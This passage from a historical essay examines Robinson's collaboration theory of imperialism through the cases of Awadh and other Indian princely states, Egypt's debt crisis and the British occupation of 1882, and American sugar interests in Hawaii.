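Robinson called the white colonist the ideal, prefabricated collaborator. Colonists had cultural ties to Europe and looked for profitable trade and investment of their own accord. Colonial politicians could keep the local bargain fairly easily, because many of the landowners and voters they had to please also wanted loans and export markets. Robinson used this to explain Britain's informal empire in Latin America and its steady transfer of power to governments in Canada and Australia. In Africa and Asia, he wrote, "institutional barriers to Europeanisation proved intractable". The imperial powers had no local bourgeoisie to work with there, so they turned to ruling oligarchies, but the new connection with Europe then weakened the oligarchies' hold on power.

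The Boers of South Africa do not fit Robinson's account of settlers well, since Britain fought two wars against their republics. The thirteen American colonies had much closer cultural ties to Britain than Argentina did, yet they left the empire after London tried to tax them. Their revolt fits his account of excessive demands better than his account of settlers. A shared interest in trade probably explains collaboration better than shared descent does, and a merchant in Shanghai or a cocoa farmer in West Africa could also have that interest.

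Settlers' local bargains also tended to exclude the people whose land they had taken, so a colonial government could be popular with its voters and still draw Britain into a frontier war.

### Predictions, and the danger of a circular argument

Robinson's theory implies that takeovers follow breakdowns in collaboration. It also bears on what outside powers demand, what they try before annexing a country, and how they govern it afterwards.

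| What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Among similar countries, those under heavier foreign demands break down sooner | Countries under light demands break down just as often |
| Trouble with taxes, troops or provinces comes before the decision to take over | Officials decide on annexation while the local government is solvent and its subjects obey it |
| The outside power first tries easier terms or a new collaborator, if one is available | It annexes the country although a capable replacement is ready to cooperate |
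| A collaborator who keeps both bargains stays in power, even where conquest would be easy | The outside power annexes a reliable partner |
| After a takeover, the new rulers soon work through local people again | Foreign officials govern for years without local intermediaries |

The last prediction is so likely to come true that confirming it proves little. With 385 administrators, the French had no other way to govern West Africa. The fourth prediction is more useful because it separates Robinson's view from that of historians such as Darwin, who thought that Britain settled for influence where it could get nothing more.

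Bührer and colleagues remark that Robinson's thesis may have been partly a truism, although most earlier historians had largely ignored local collaboration. Any government needs some cooperation to last and must have lost some if it falls. The theory adds to this only if historians can identify a breakdown in collaboration from evidence other than the takeover that followed.

The collaborative bargain has broken down when the collaborator stops delivering something he agreed to deliver, and the local bargain when tax collectors, soldiers or whole provinces stop following his orders. The two breakdowns are worth dating separately. The invented ruler could pay his creditors on time for a year by leaving his soldiers unpaid, and a foreign consul who watched only the interest payments would think all was well.

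A test of whether collaboration broke down has to use terms that both sides had already agreed. Otherwise an outside power can produce a breakdown whenever it likes by asking for more until the ruler refuses. If a ruler has paid his debts and kept his treaties, and then refuses a new demand for a naval base, he has not failed to deliver what he agreed to. The historian then has to explain why the foreigners wanted the base. The test also has to treat all countries alike. If a year of unpaid interest counts as a breakdown in a country that Britain occupied, it must also count in one that Britain left alone.

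Written agreements also need to be read with care. Imperial agents wanted proof of local consent to show rival powers and their own governments, and Bührer and colleagues warn that they often obtained it by coercion. A treaty that a ruler signed under threat from a warship is weak evidence that he ever thought the bargain worth keeping.

### Europe's part in the explanation

Brewer accepted the theory's main outline and thought that Marxists could learn from it. He agreed with Robinson that the long debate over whether imperialism had economic or political motives was "ultimately futile". But he objected that Robinson took Europe's drive to expand for granted and tried to explain everything by the obstacles it met elsewhere. Robinson also assumed that Europe had a great economic and military advantage throughout, so that it could take control wherever it was willing to pay. Brewer pointed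 out that this advantage must have varied over time, and so must the gains from control. If governments weighed costs against benefits, changes in Europe affected their decisions as much as changes in Africa or Asia did.

This objection seems right. Even in the invented kingdom, the supply of loans, the interest rate and the price of a garrison all depend on conditions abroad. Local causes alone also do not easily explain how quickly Africa was partitioned. Unrelated local crises would not normally occur so close together, so they probably had a common cause, such as easier foreign credit, more effective weapons or sharper rivalry between the powers.

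Robinson had part of an answer. In a definition that Bührer and colleagues quote, he called imperialism "an inter-continental process" whose true metropolis lay in the "changing relativities" of centre and periphery, rather than in either one. This definition allows changes in Europe to matter but does not explain them.

The economic historian David Landes started from the inequality of power that Robinson assumed. In *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (1981), Landes argued, much like Waltz, that a disparity of power itself invites exploitation of the weaker side. In his view, someone will always exploit the disparity and always find a justification, so historians should study the distribution of power more than the motives for using it. His argument does not require collaborators, so if a much stronger empire left a weak but cooperative ruler in place for generations, that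 is evidence for Robinson and against Landes.

### Collaborators, cooperation and clients

Bührer and colleagues point out that French and German readers can't easily take "collaborator" as a neutral word, because it recalls those who worked with the Nazi occupiers. In former colonies it can suggest treason to a nation that often did not exist at the time. The word also makes collaboration look like the opposite of resistance, though the same person might do both.

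Bührer and colleagues prefer "cooperation" but acknowledge that it can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly, and that even "forced cooperation" is too mild for slavery. They reserve "collaboration" for people who served an empire voluntarily while knowing that it would profoundly change or destroy the existing order. Ghulam Husain Khan is their example. This definition brings back some of the moral judgement that Robinson wanted to avoid, and it requires historians to know what somebody expected decades before the results were clear. The neutral sense is more practical for explaining takeovers because it depends on what people delivered.

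Bührer and colleagues' criticism of Robinson's focus on elites has more bearing on his theory. He wrote mainly about high politics and bargains between leaders, whereas they also want to study clerks, interpreters, guards, teachers and soldiers. Some of these people could break a bargain that their superiors wanted to keep. A ruler who was willing to cooperate could still lose power if his unpaid soldiers mutinied. Robinson's contract between collaborators and their subjects allows for this, but a historian who reads only the correspondence between consuls and ministers will probably miss it.

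Bührer and colleagues also find the division into colonizers and colonized too simple. T. E. Lawrence, a British officer, helped to lead the Arab Revolt during the First World War. He then advised the Arab prince Faisal's delegation at the Paris peace conference and often sided with it against the powers that wanted to divide the Ottoman Empire. Some of his countrymen accused him of having gone native. He doesn't fit neatly on either side of a bargain between Britain and the Arabs, and neither do many other foreigners who worked for local rulers. The wider word "intermediary" covers them, but historians still have to establish in each case whose interests they served.

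Much like Robinson, Newbury (2003) asked in *Patrons, clients, and empire* how European officials managed to govern so many societies for so long. Newbury rejected "collaboration" and "indirect rule" as explanations and looked at the hierarchies that existed before the Europeans came. Chiefs, emirs and sultans already had followers who depended on them, and European officials used these arrangements as a model for governing territory. Local rulers who accepted European authority gained economic advantages and security for their dynasties. They also knew that the Europeans might depose them if they refused.

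Bührer and colleagues think this model suits early encounters, when small groups of Europeans entered other societies as clients themselves, but is limited to unequal and pre-modern relationships. It would not easily describe a bargain between a foreign bank and an elected finance minister. The model is also closer to Robinson's theory than Newbury's rejection of the word suggests, because a chief with a patron above him and followers below him still has to satisfy both.

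Newbury's attention to the threat of deposition adds something important. Robinson's language of bargains can make it sound as if a ruler was free to refuse, when he might have been deposed for doing so. Such a ruler has good reason to meet foreign demands even when they ruin his support at home, so he may look like a reliable partner until his own army turns against him.

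## Indian princely states: Awadh, the lapsed states and Hyderabad

The East India Company, a British trading company that had become a territorial government, dealt with hundreds of Indian rulers. It annexed some of its allies and left others on their thrones, so historians can compare rulers who worked with the same outside power. In 1910 the British still recognised about 680 princely states, which covered about 45 percent of India, excluding Burma and Sind, and contained 23 percent of its population (Iyer 2010, *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*).

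Britain controlled the defence and foreign relations of these princely states, so most were already protectorates in practice. The question is why Britain also annexed some of them.

### An army at the ruler's expense

Under the usual arrangement, a subsidiary alliance, the Company stationed troops in or near a ruler's territory and promised to defend him. The ruler paid for the troops in cash or handed over districts whose taxes would cover the cost. He also gave up independent diplomacy and accepted a Resident, a British officer who lived at his court, reported on it and gave advice. After its victories in central India in 1817–18, the Company treated all the states as subordinates. They could not declare war, deal with one another or employ Europeans without its permission. Many also owed tribute, which in Iyer's sample ranged from nothing to 28 percent of a state's revenue.

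The alliance gave the Company soldiers at Indian taxpayers' expense and protected the ruler from rebels as well as neighbours. The ruler then had less need to keep his own landholders content, so he could neglect the local half of Robinson's double bargain.

A Resident's control over a court was often weak. *Empire of Influence* (Wilkinson 2023) describes the early Residency system as an experiment that Indians exploited and resisted, and whose tactics Company officials disputed among themselves. The Asian Review of Books' review of the book recounts two of its examples. In 1816 the ruler of Awadh asked the governor-general for a dead relative's property. The governor-general refused, but the ruler celebrated in public as if he had agreed, and the bewildered Resident found that everybody believed it. At Hyderabad in 1808, the ruler turned down the Resident's invitation to an entertainment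 because of a rumour that the Company meant to depose him. People at court found the rumour quite believable, even though the Company's own Resident had too little influence to get the ruler to attend. The Resident was afraid to deny the rumour openly in case that made it more convincing.

### Awadh pays with half its territory

Awadh, which British records call Oudh or Oude, was a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain. The Company defeated Awadh's ruler in 1764, and in the settlement of 1765 returned most of his territory in exchange for money and an alliance. It then charged more for its protection. According to *Oude*, a page by the Families in British India Society (FIBIS), the ruler eventually could not pay his dues. He gave up the fort at Allahabad, and later the large regions of Rohilkhand and the lower Doab.

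He surrendered those regions in a treaty of 1801. *A Journey Through the Kingdom of Oude, in 1849-1850*, which Sleeman wrote as Resident at the capital, Lucknow, gives its terms. Awadh ceded about half its territory, which yielded some 13.5 million rupees (£1.35 million) a year. In return, the Company promised to defend the other half against foreign and domestic enemies and never again to charge for doing so. The ruler had to dismiss most of his army, which fell from 80,000 men to 30,000. He also promised to govern for the prosperity of his subjects, through his own officers, and to follow British advice. By 1846–47 the Company was collecting 21.2 million rupees a year from nearly the same districts.

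Awadh had therefore paid for its protection in advance and could not fall behind on payments again. It could still break its promise of good government, but the treaty did not say who would decide whether it had done so, or how.

The arrangement worked fairly well under Saadat Ali Khan, who signed the treaty. He found the treasury empty in 1797 and left 140 million rupees in it when he died in 1814. British troops helped him control the great landholders. But British officers disliked enforcing tax demands they could not verify, and they often sympathised with the landholders. The Company told its Residents to investigate each request before supplying soldiers. Sleeman thought this hopeless, since a Resident could never hear both sides fully and fairly.

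In 1823 the Company's government in India admitted that its troops were doing harm. Landholders rebuilt their forts the year after the soldiers dismantled them, and the repeated use of a foreign army to collect taxes destroyed respect for the king. Meanwhile, ministers at Lucknow who wanted to escape British scrutiny were enlarging Awadh's army, which reached nearly 68,000 men by 1837, most of them without any discipline. The Company objected that this army exceeded the treaty limit, although its own reluctance to lend troops was one reason Awadh had raised it.

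Governors-general threatened to take over Awadh's administration in 1831 and again in 1847, when Lord Hardinge gave the new king, Wajid Ali Shah, two years to reform it. According to Sleeman, the king ignored public business and saw only women, singers and eunuchs. The great landholders had about 250 mud forts and 100,000 armed men, and paid the state no more than a third of their net rents. The Company annexed Awadh on 7 February 1856, after Wajid Ali refused to sign away the administration.

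### Where the misrule came from

Mukherjee (1980), in *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, argues that the alliance with the British produced much of Awadh's misgovernment. It made the kings depend on British troops to control the landholders, and after 1830 the Company withdrew that help while still demanding reform. Kings who could neither ignore the Resident nor carry out his advice turned to private pleasures. Mukherjee adds that European trade had been draining Awadh's economy since 1765.

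Most of this fits the evidence, although Mukherjee goes too far in writing that the kings had no support left. Sleeman counted three infantry regiments at Lucknow and two elsewhere in the kingdom, and thought their presence alone strengthened the king, even if Residents seldom let him use them. Sleeman was arguing for British management, so he may have described Awadh as worse than it was. The official letters he quoted are therefore more persuasive where they count against the Company, as the 1823 letter does.

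Saadat Ali's success is the main difficulty for Mukherjee's argument, because he governed under the same treaty and with the same half of the kingdom as his successors. But he was unusually able, and the Company lent him troops freely. The alliance seems to have left Awadh dependent on having both an able ruler and freely lent troops. It also protected bad kings from overthrow, since the Company was bound to defend them against their own subjects and sometimes chose them. In 1837 it enthroned the dead king's elderly uncle, though Sleeman wrote that the people had never considered the uncle's claim.

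British policy therefore helped cause the misrule, but the misrule does not explain the timing of the annexation. Officials had complained of misrule for decades, and Awadh had not become less loyal or solvent. When Wajid Ali came to the throne in 1847, the treasury held 9.2 million rupees, as well as gold and British government securities.

Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, wanted Awadh. In 1851 he called it "a cherry which will drop into our mouths some day", and in 1855 he wrote that he would not mind overthrowing its government as a parting stroke. His administration had run deficits of about £2 million in each of the previous two financial years, and the day after the annexation he noted that the queen had gained £1.3 million in revenue. Mukherjee doesn't think money alone explains the decision, and points out that a separately governed kingdom in the middle of British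 north India was an administrative nuisance. Sleeman had proposed that British officers run Awadh and pay the surplus to the royal family and its dependants. A treaty of 1837 had provided for temporary management on similar terms, after which the territory would return to the king. If misrule had been the only concern, either plan would have dealt with it without annexation.

### Rulers who died without heirs

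Dalhousie also annexed states he did not accuse of governing badly. Under his doctrine of lapse, when a ruler died without a natural heir, the Company would refuse to recognise an adopted one and would take the state unless there was a strong political reason not to. Earlier administrators had often accepted adoptions. Iyer counted how many rulers in a sample of the larger states died without natural heirs and recorded what happened next.

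| Period | Rulers who died without a natural heir | States annexed by lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1819–1835 | 11 | 0 |
| 1836–1847 | 15 | 1 |
| 1848–1856 (Dalhousie) | 8 | 4 |
| 1857–1884 | 16 | 0 |

The four states that Dalhousie took were Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. Jhansi shows the change of policy clearly. Its rulers had died without heirs in 1835 and 1838, and both times the British installed a successor. When it happened again in 1853, Dalhousie annexed the state. The other four states survived for reasons that had little to do with how well they served the Company. Its directors in London overruled the annexation of Karauli. Orchha had an earlier agreement that allowed an adoption, and a nephew succeeded in Chhatarpur. Dalhousie did annex Ajaigarh, but his successor, Lord Canning, gave it back after its royal family stayed loyal in 1857.

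These annexations are hard to explain as a breakdown of collaboration, as Robinson would. A ruler's childless death was a local event, but collaboration could continue if an adopted son could keep the same promises, and for thirty years the British had usually assumed that he could. Landes's emphasis on unequal power explains the annexations little better, since the Company could have overpowered Jhansi as easily in 1835 as in 1853. The difference was the governor-general and his beliefs about what the Company should do.

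Iyer used the same deaths to study the long-run effects of direct rule on a region. Simply comparing annexed districts with princely states would mislead, because the British had tended to annex better farmland. Districts that came under direct rule had about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, against 1,080 in the princely states. But whether a ruler died childless between 1848 and 1856 was largely chance, and it strongly affected whether his state became British. Economists use such an event, called an instrument, to separate the effect of annexation from the reasons for it.

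The sample was 73 states that the Company had not annexed before 1848, covering 181 modern districts; the main calculations used 71 states and 163 districts. A ruler's dying childless in Dalhousie's years raised the chance of direct rule by about 67 percentage points. Childless deaths in other years had no such effect, and neither did the deaths of rulers with heirs in Dalhousie's years. Of the 65 states where no ruler died childless under Dalhousie, he annexed only three: Punjab by conquest, Awadh for misrule and Berar for debt.

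Iyer found that direct rule left districts with worse public services. In 1981 and 1991, 37 percent fewer villages had middle schools and 46 percent fewer had good roads than expected under a prince. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with later censuses and found that such gaps had closed by 2001. They credit government programmes aimed at poorly served areas. Iyer's finding casts doubt on the claim that annexation brought better government, but it rests on only four lapsed states. It is little guide to Awadh, where the complaint was of armed disorder, not a lack of schools.

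### Hyderabad defaults and survives

Hyderabad, in southern India, was the largest princely state, at 98,000 square miles. Its ruler, the Nizam, ceded territory to the Company in 1800, a year before Awadh did, but Hyderabad later fell into debt over the cost of British-controlled forces. The Victorian Web's *India in 1856* records that it assigned the province of Berar to the British in 1853 to pay for them. Iyer counts this as an annexation, and it amounted to one for the people of Berar, though the Nizam kept the rest of his state.

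In 1848 Dalhousie wrote that Awadh and Hyderabad were both "on the highroad to be taken under our management". He could not use the doctrine of lapse against either, because both rulers had heirs. Hyderabad had more clearly failed to keep its bargain, since an unpaid debt is easier to prove than misgovernment. Yet Britain annexed Awadh, which was solvent, and never annexed Hyderabad.

The kind of failure may partly explain why Britain annexed Awadh but not Hyderabad. Hyderabad could settle its debt by giving up a province, and taking one cost Britain much less than governing the whole state. Awadh was charged with general misrule, which it could not settle by giving up territory. Geography probably mattered too, as Awadh lay among British districts in the north. Timing may also have saved Hyderabad, since Dalhousie left India in 1856 and the revolt of 1857 ended annexation.

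### The return to indirect rule

The revolt of 1857 began among the Company's Indian soldiers, many of whom came from Awadh, and it became a general rising there. The British had removed a king whom many people mourned and whose court's spending had supported soldiers, weavers and other craftsmen. They had then tried to collect taxes without the talukdars, the great landholders, and had nearly halved the talukdars' holdings. In some areas they had also set taxes far too high. According to Mukherjee, almost all the talukdars of southern Awadh joined the rising, and their peasants fought beside them.

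Many princes, by contrast, sent troops to help the British and sheltered Europeans. When the British Crown took over from the Company in 1858, Queen Victoria's proclamation renounced further territorial expansion, and the new government promised to recognise adopted heirs. After that, Britain acquired only one district from the princely states in Iyer's study, through an exchange with the ruler of Gwalior.

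Princely governments still failed, but the British now replaced the ruler instead of annexing the state. In 1860 Canning reserved the right to intervene against abuses serious enough to threaten disorder. Of the 71 states in Iyer's main sample, 21 had a ruler deposed between 1858 and 1947. Usually a brother, son or cousin replaced him, or a British administrator governed until a new ruler took charge. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, forced fifteen rulers to abdicate or suspended their powers. Under this policy Wajid Ali Shah would probably have lost his throne to a relative, and Awadh could have remained a princely state until India's independence.

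## Egypt, 1876 to 1882: foreign creditors and the fall of a cooperating government

While Hyderabad's ruler lost a province because of debt, Egypt's debts led to a British army in Cairo. Robinson and Gallagher relied on Egypt more than on any other case.

Egypt was legally a province of the Ottoman Empire, but one family had ruled it since 1805. The head of the family, who came to be called the Khedive, had his own army and collected his own taxes.

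### Ismail's loans

Egypt owed £3.3 million when Ismail came to power in 1863. When he lost his throne in 1879, it owed about £100 million, according to *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol* (Bay 2024), a study of the bankruptcy. Ismail spent heavily on irrigation, railways and the Suez Canal. He also sent money and gifts to Constantinople, where in 1872 he obtained the right to borrow without asking the sultan. In the extracts from *Africa and the Victorians* on The Victorian Web, Robinson and Gallagher describe Ismail as apparently just the collaborator Lord Palmerston had dreamed of. Palmerston was the British foreign secretary who forced Egypt to open its markets around 1840.

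Ismail was soon borrowing mainly to service earlier loans. In 1868 he borrowed £11.9 million and promised not to borrow again for five years, but he took out new loans in 1870 and 1872. In 1873 he raised £32 million to clear a floating debt of about £28 million, which consisted of short-term bills that he had to keep renewing at high interest. *The Egyptian Campaigns*, a history of Britain's wars in Egypt, records that two years later the floating debt was back to £21.3 million and he could not pay his officials on time. It puts his total liabilities in late 1875 at nearly £78 million, while Bay, using British Foreign Office papers, gives £95.8 million. By then Ismail had pledged almost all the state's general revenue as security for loans.

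Egypt's revenue in 1875 was £9.16 million. Administration and payments on three of the long-term loans took £7.73 million, which left £1.43 million for the floating debt and any emergency. The Soviet historian Vladimir Lutsky blamed the bankers. In *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969), he estimated that Egypt had paid at least £50 million in interest by 1876 and spent only £5–6 million on public works. Bay puts more of the blame on Ismail's policies, but also blames the rivalry between Britain and France. Both explanations are plausible, since Ismail could borrow recklessly only because lenders financed him, and they charged more as the risk rose.

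In October 1875 the Ottoman government defaulted on its debt, and European lenders stopped trusting Egypt as well. The next month Ismail sold his 176,602 shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government for £4 million. The money covered only that year's most urgent payments.

Ismail had asked Britain for two financial experts, hoping they would reassure lenders. Britain sent a politician, Stephen Cave, to investigate first. Ismail objected that if he opened his accounts to one power he could not refuse the others, and might end up with an international commission over his finances. But the bankers would not lend until they had seen Cave's report, so he gave way. France and Italy promptly demanded missions of their own. In April 1876 Ismail suspended payment on his treasury bills.

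### What financial control cost the Khedive

In May 1876 France, Italy and Austria took the lead in setting up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission to collect money for the creditors. Britain did not send a member until 1877. Local tax officials paid the commissioners directly from the revenues of several provinces, the cities of Cairo and Alexandria, the customs, and the salt and tobacco taxes. Ismail could not change these taxes or borrow again without the commission's consent, so he could no longer use them to reward loyal landowners or calm restless districts.

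British bondholders were dissatisfied with the terms. They sent George Goschen, whose family's bank had handled many of the Egyptian loans, to negotiate alongside a French banker. The resulting settlement of November 1876 placed two controllers-general, one British and one French, over Egypt's revenue and spending. It fixed the main debt at £59 million, on which Egypt would pay 6 percent interest and another 1 percent towards repayment. That came to £4.1 million a year, about 45 percent of the government's 1875 revenue, and Egypt had other loans to pay as well.

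Egypt then had a very bad harvest, and war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire strained its finances further. Late in 1878 the finance minister, the Englishman Rivers Wilson, insisted on collecting every overdue tax in Upper Egypt, although people there had almost no money. More than 10,000 people died in the famine, as Schölch (1976) notes in *The 'Men on the Spot' and the English Occupation of Egypt*, citing Wilson's memoirs.

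Wilson held his post because a commission of inquiry had recommended that Ismail give up personal rule, and Ismail had accepted a cabinet with a British minister of finance and a French minister of public works. Ismail also surrendered his family's large estates as security for a new loan of £8.5 million, and three commissioners, only one of them Egyptian, took over running the estates. Some of the inquiry's complaints were justified, such as those about arbitrary taxes and forced labour on the Khedive's land. But each remedy took away some of the money or authority that Ismail had used to keep his followers.

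In April 1879 Ismail dismissed the European ministers and presented himself as the leader of Egyptian resistance. Rich landowners supported him, and his new all-Egyptian cabinet refused any debt settlement that involved foreign intervention. In Robinson's terms, Ismail had abandoned his collaborative bargain with the Europeans to save the one he had with his own society.

The British government came close to using force against Khedive Ismail, but instead joined the other powers in pressing the sultan to remove him. By the end of June 1879, Ismail's son Tewfik was Khedive. This fits the prediction that an outside power will try a new collaborator before it tries to rule directly.

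### From Tewfik to the invasion

Tewfik agreed to nearly everything. He took back the two controllers, including Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer. The Law of Liquidation of 1880 lowered the interest on the main debt and divided Egypt's revenue between its creditors and its government.

Tewfik had very little to win support with. Landowners faced higher taxes and the loss of old exemptions, and some had lost land over unpaid debts. Officials resented the Europeans who held many of the best posts, army officers had lost their jobs to budget cuts, and religious scholars objected to Christian control and to changes in the law. Robinson and Gallagher thought the powers had made Tewfik look like "a Christian puppet" to his people. Even his prime minister, Riaz Pasha, hesitated to meet all the foreign demands. In December 1879 the British consul-general, Edward Malet, complained that Riaz was unwilling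 to use "violent measures" to collect overdue taxes.

The opposition became dangerous when it gained the army's support. On 9 September 1881 Tewfik ordered unreliable regiments out of Cairo, along with Colonel Ahmed Urabi, the leader of the nationalist officers. Lutsky describes this as disguised exile. The soldiers revolted instead, and Tewfik had to dismiss Riaz. An assembly of notables soon claimed a say over the budget. In January 1882 Britain and France answered with a joint note supporting the Khedive, which must have made Egyptians associate him more closely with the foreigners. Urabi joined the cabinet as war minister a few weeks later.

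British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. On 11 June, rioters in the city attacked Europeans. A month later, British ships under Admiral Beauchamp Seymour bombarded the forts; the French took no part. The ships destroyed the coastal batteries in a few hours, but the Egyptian army withdrew inland, so only an invasion could defeat it, as Faulkner explains in the campaign history *All Sir Garnet!*

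Tewfik, who had moved his court to Alexandria, declared Urabi a rebel. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Urabi then obtained a ruling from scholars at al-Azhar, Cairo's centre of Islamic learning, that condemned Tewfik as a traitor to his country and his religion. On 13 September the British general Garnet Wolseley defeated the Egyptian army at Tel el-Kebir, and the occupation began.

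Egypt broke its bargain with the creditors in 1876, when it defaulted, and again in 1879, when Ismail's new cabinet refused their terms, but neither breach led to an invasion. When Britain invaded in 1882, the 1880 settlement was still in force, and the creditors complained that a nationalist government might suspend it. The Khedive's local bargain had clearly failed before the takeover, since his army had stopped obeying him ten months before the bombardment. But Britain acted more out of fear about the debt, and perhaps about the canal, than in response to an actual failure to pay.

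### Collapse in Egypt or ambition in London

Bierschenk's 1977 thesis, *Die englische Ägyptenpolitik Anfang der 1880er Jahre und der Imperialismus*, summarizes Robinson and Gallagher's explanation of the British invasion in four claims. The revolt against the Khedive and the foreign controllers caused the invasion. The prime minister, William Gladstone, and his cabinet agreed to it slowly and unwillingly, to forestall the French. They planned a brief police operation. Their purpose was to protect the Suez Canal, Britain's main route to India.

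The explanation rests largely on how ministers described the crisis. By 1881, Robinson and Gallagher wrote, Egypt was "on the verge of anarchy", with restless peasants, discontented landlords and a mutinous army. Gladstone's record supports their view that he was reluctant. In 1877, while out of office, he published an article against occupying Egypt. But he also argued in it that ships could reach India around the Cape without the canal, and that the longer passage would hardly be a matter of life and death for the Indian empire. If he still believed this in 1882, the canal was a weak reason for him to invade.

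Others in the government took the canal more seriously. Charles Dilke, the junior minister at the Foreign Office, told Parliament that British trade made up 82 percent of its traffic. Bierschenk finds the timing suspicious. Just after the bombardment, Gladstone denied that it had much to do with the bondholders, but the government struggled to say what it had been for. Dilke cited the canal as the reason about ten days later, when the cabinet had already decided to send an army. In *The British Occupation of Egypt* (1978), Galbraith and al-Sayyid-Marsot argue that governments often stumble into major decisions through bad information and miscalculation, then sincerely persuade themselves that they were serving the national interest.

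In *The Victorians and Africa* (1986), Anthony Hopkins rejected most of Robinson and Gallagher's account. He argued that later research did not support the picture of a reluctant Britain reacting to disorder, protecting the canal or following a French lead. He placed the causes in Britain, which had large and growing interests in Egypt that both Conservative and Liberal governments had defended since the default. He also denied Robinson and Gallagher's claim that the occupation set off the scramble for West and East Africa.

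Weapons and Warfare makes much the same case and gives some figures. In 1880 Britain took 80 percent of Egypt's exports and supplied 44 percent of its imports. British investors held more than half the public debt in 1873, and after the settlement of 1880 many French holders sold their bonds in London. Gladstone had 37 percent of his investments in Egyptian stock in 1882. The account suggests that he would readily have understood the creditors' view if somebody presented it as a matter of principle, though it doesn't claim he acted for personal gain.

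These interests help explain why Britain cared about Egypt, but not why it invaded in 1882 in particular. Large investments did not always lead to occupation. Britain did not occupy Argentina after its debt crisis of 1890, and the Ottoman government defaulted, accepted foreign debt collectors in 1881 and remained independent.

Hopkins's case is stronger on the supposed collapse of order, because much of the evidence for it came from officials who wanted Britain to act. Auckland Colvin, the British controller of Egypt's finances, was also Egyptian correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, so he was reporting on a movement that threatened his position. Schölch thinks Colvin was the driving force behind Malet. On 17 May 1882 Malet assured the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, that the Egyptian nation was eager to be rid of a "military despotism". On 17 October, after the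 war, he called Urabi "the acknowledged leader of the people against armed Christian intervention". The invasion may have won Urabi new supporters, but Malet's reversal makes his May report hard to trust.

Both sides accept that foreign control provoked opposition in Egypt. They disagree about whether the revolt had left Egypt without a working government, whether it endangered the canal, and how unwilling the British cabinet was to intervene.

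More recent work supports parts of both accounts. In *Decisions for Empire*, Mulligan (2020) finds that two ministers, Lord Hartington and Lord Northbrook, together overturned the policy of Gladstone and Granville in June 1882. If so, Gladstone and Granville were really reluctant to intervene, but they were overruled. Hartington and Northbrook soon disagreed over using Indian troops and seeking international support, but both thought Egypt important to the security of the empire, which suggests that strategy was more than an excuse invented in July. Mulligan also shows that the Alexandria riot turned Liberal members of Parliament towards intervention, and argues that opinion in Parliament mattered more than the press. The riot therefore helps to explain the timing, as Robinson and Gallagher would expect, though it fell far short of a collapse of the Egyptian state.

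On the most convincing reading, the revolt forced the British cabinet to choose, and British interests and the balance of power within the cabinet explain why it chose to invade. The local breakdown was real, but Britain and the other creditor powers had helped cause it.

### A friendly government that could stand alone

Gladstone's government intended to defeat Urabi, restore the Khedive's authority and leave. Bierschenk records that Britain issued 66 official statements between 1882 and 1924 that its troops would soon withdraw. The last foreign soldier left in 1956.

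The plan needed an Egyptian government that would pay the creditors and protect foreigners without British troops to keep it in power. Tewfik was willing to do this but could not command his own army, and the British had made an enemy of Urabi, who could. By defeating Urabi, they destroyed the army that any independent Egyptian government would have had to rely on. They also restored Tewfik, who had sided with the foreigners while the British fleet shelled Alexandria. If the troops had gone home at once, he would have faced the same angry landowners, officers and scholars as before, with less authority over them. Britain could not easily buy him support by easing the debt, because the French government and bondholders refused to let it weaken the Caisse.

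Britain could in theory have looked for a collaborator among the nationalists, but British officials had little faith in Egyptian self-government. In *Modern Egypt* (1908), Cromer doubted that any country that was at least partly civilised had ever suddenly handed power to "a class so ignorant as the pure Egyptians". He was defending an occupation he had run for more than twenty years, so his view is poor evidence of what Egyptians could have done in 1882. But it helps to explain why the British, having lost one collaborator, restored Tewfik and put their own advisers in his ministries.

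## Hawaii, 1875 to 1898: from planter influence to annexation

Britain stayed in Egypt because nobody it trusted there could hold power without its support. In Hawaii, residents with close ties to the United States seized power themselves in 1893 and sought annexation by Washington, which at first refused.

Hawaii was then an independent kingdom under Native Hawaiian rulers, with an elected lower house. Missionaries from New England, who began arriving in 1820, and other foreigners often sat in its cabinets. New diseases had killed much of the population. La Croix, in *Economic History of Hawaii*, puts the population at about 130,000 in 1831–32 and 57,000 in 1872, when nine in ten people were Native Hawaiian.

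### Sugar and land

Between 1850 and 1870, an American tariff of 20 to 42 percent kept Hawaii's sugar industry small. Sugar interests helped elect Kalākaua as king in 1874, and he immediately asked the United States for a trade agreement. The two countries signed a reciprocity treaty in January 1875, and it came into force the next year. According to GovInfo's *Convention between the United States of America and His Majesty the King*, unrefined Hawaiian sugar could enter the United States duty-free, and a long list of American goods could enter Hawaii on the same terms. While the treaty lasted, the king could not lease a port to any other power or give another country the same trade terms. After seven years, either government could end it with a year's notice.

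Evers and Grynaviski (2024), in *Sugar and Paradise*, argue that American entrepreneurs in Hawaii created the American interest in the islands that many scholars take for granted. In their account, the entrepreneurs did this by lobbying and by changing how people in both countries saw the costs and benefits of empire. One of these entrepreneurs, Henry Carter, signed the treaty as a negotiator for Hawaii.

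Hawaii sent 21 million pounds of sugar to the United States in 1876 and 224.5 million in 1890. Plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892, and most of the new workers came under contract from China, Japan and Portugal. By 1890 Native Hawaiians made up 45 percent of the population.

The treaty's gains went to Hawaiian planters, according to the American economist Frank Taussig in a chapter available as Econlib's *Hawaii*. Most of the sugar Americans ate still came from countries subject to a duty of about two cents a pound, so the American price had to cover it. Hawaiian planters sold at the same price and kept the two cents. On the exports of 1890 this came to about $4.5 million, roughly a third of the value of everything Hawaii exported.

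Few commoners owned land that could have earned them a share. In the 1840s the kingdom had begun to introduce private ownership of land, which chiefs had previously held at the king's pleasure. The government, the king and the chiefs received nearly all of it. The University of Hawaii at Manoa Library's *Blount Report* contains the findings of James Blount, whom an American president later sent to investigate the overthrow. He recorded that 11,132 commoners received 27,830 acres, an average of two and a half acres each, and that the majority got nothing. From 1850 foreigners could buy land too, and many chiefs sold. The summary of the Library of Congress' *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1894. Appendix 2* puts the foreign share at 90 percent by the 1890s. That probably refers to private land only, since the king and government had received more than half of the total.

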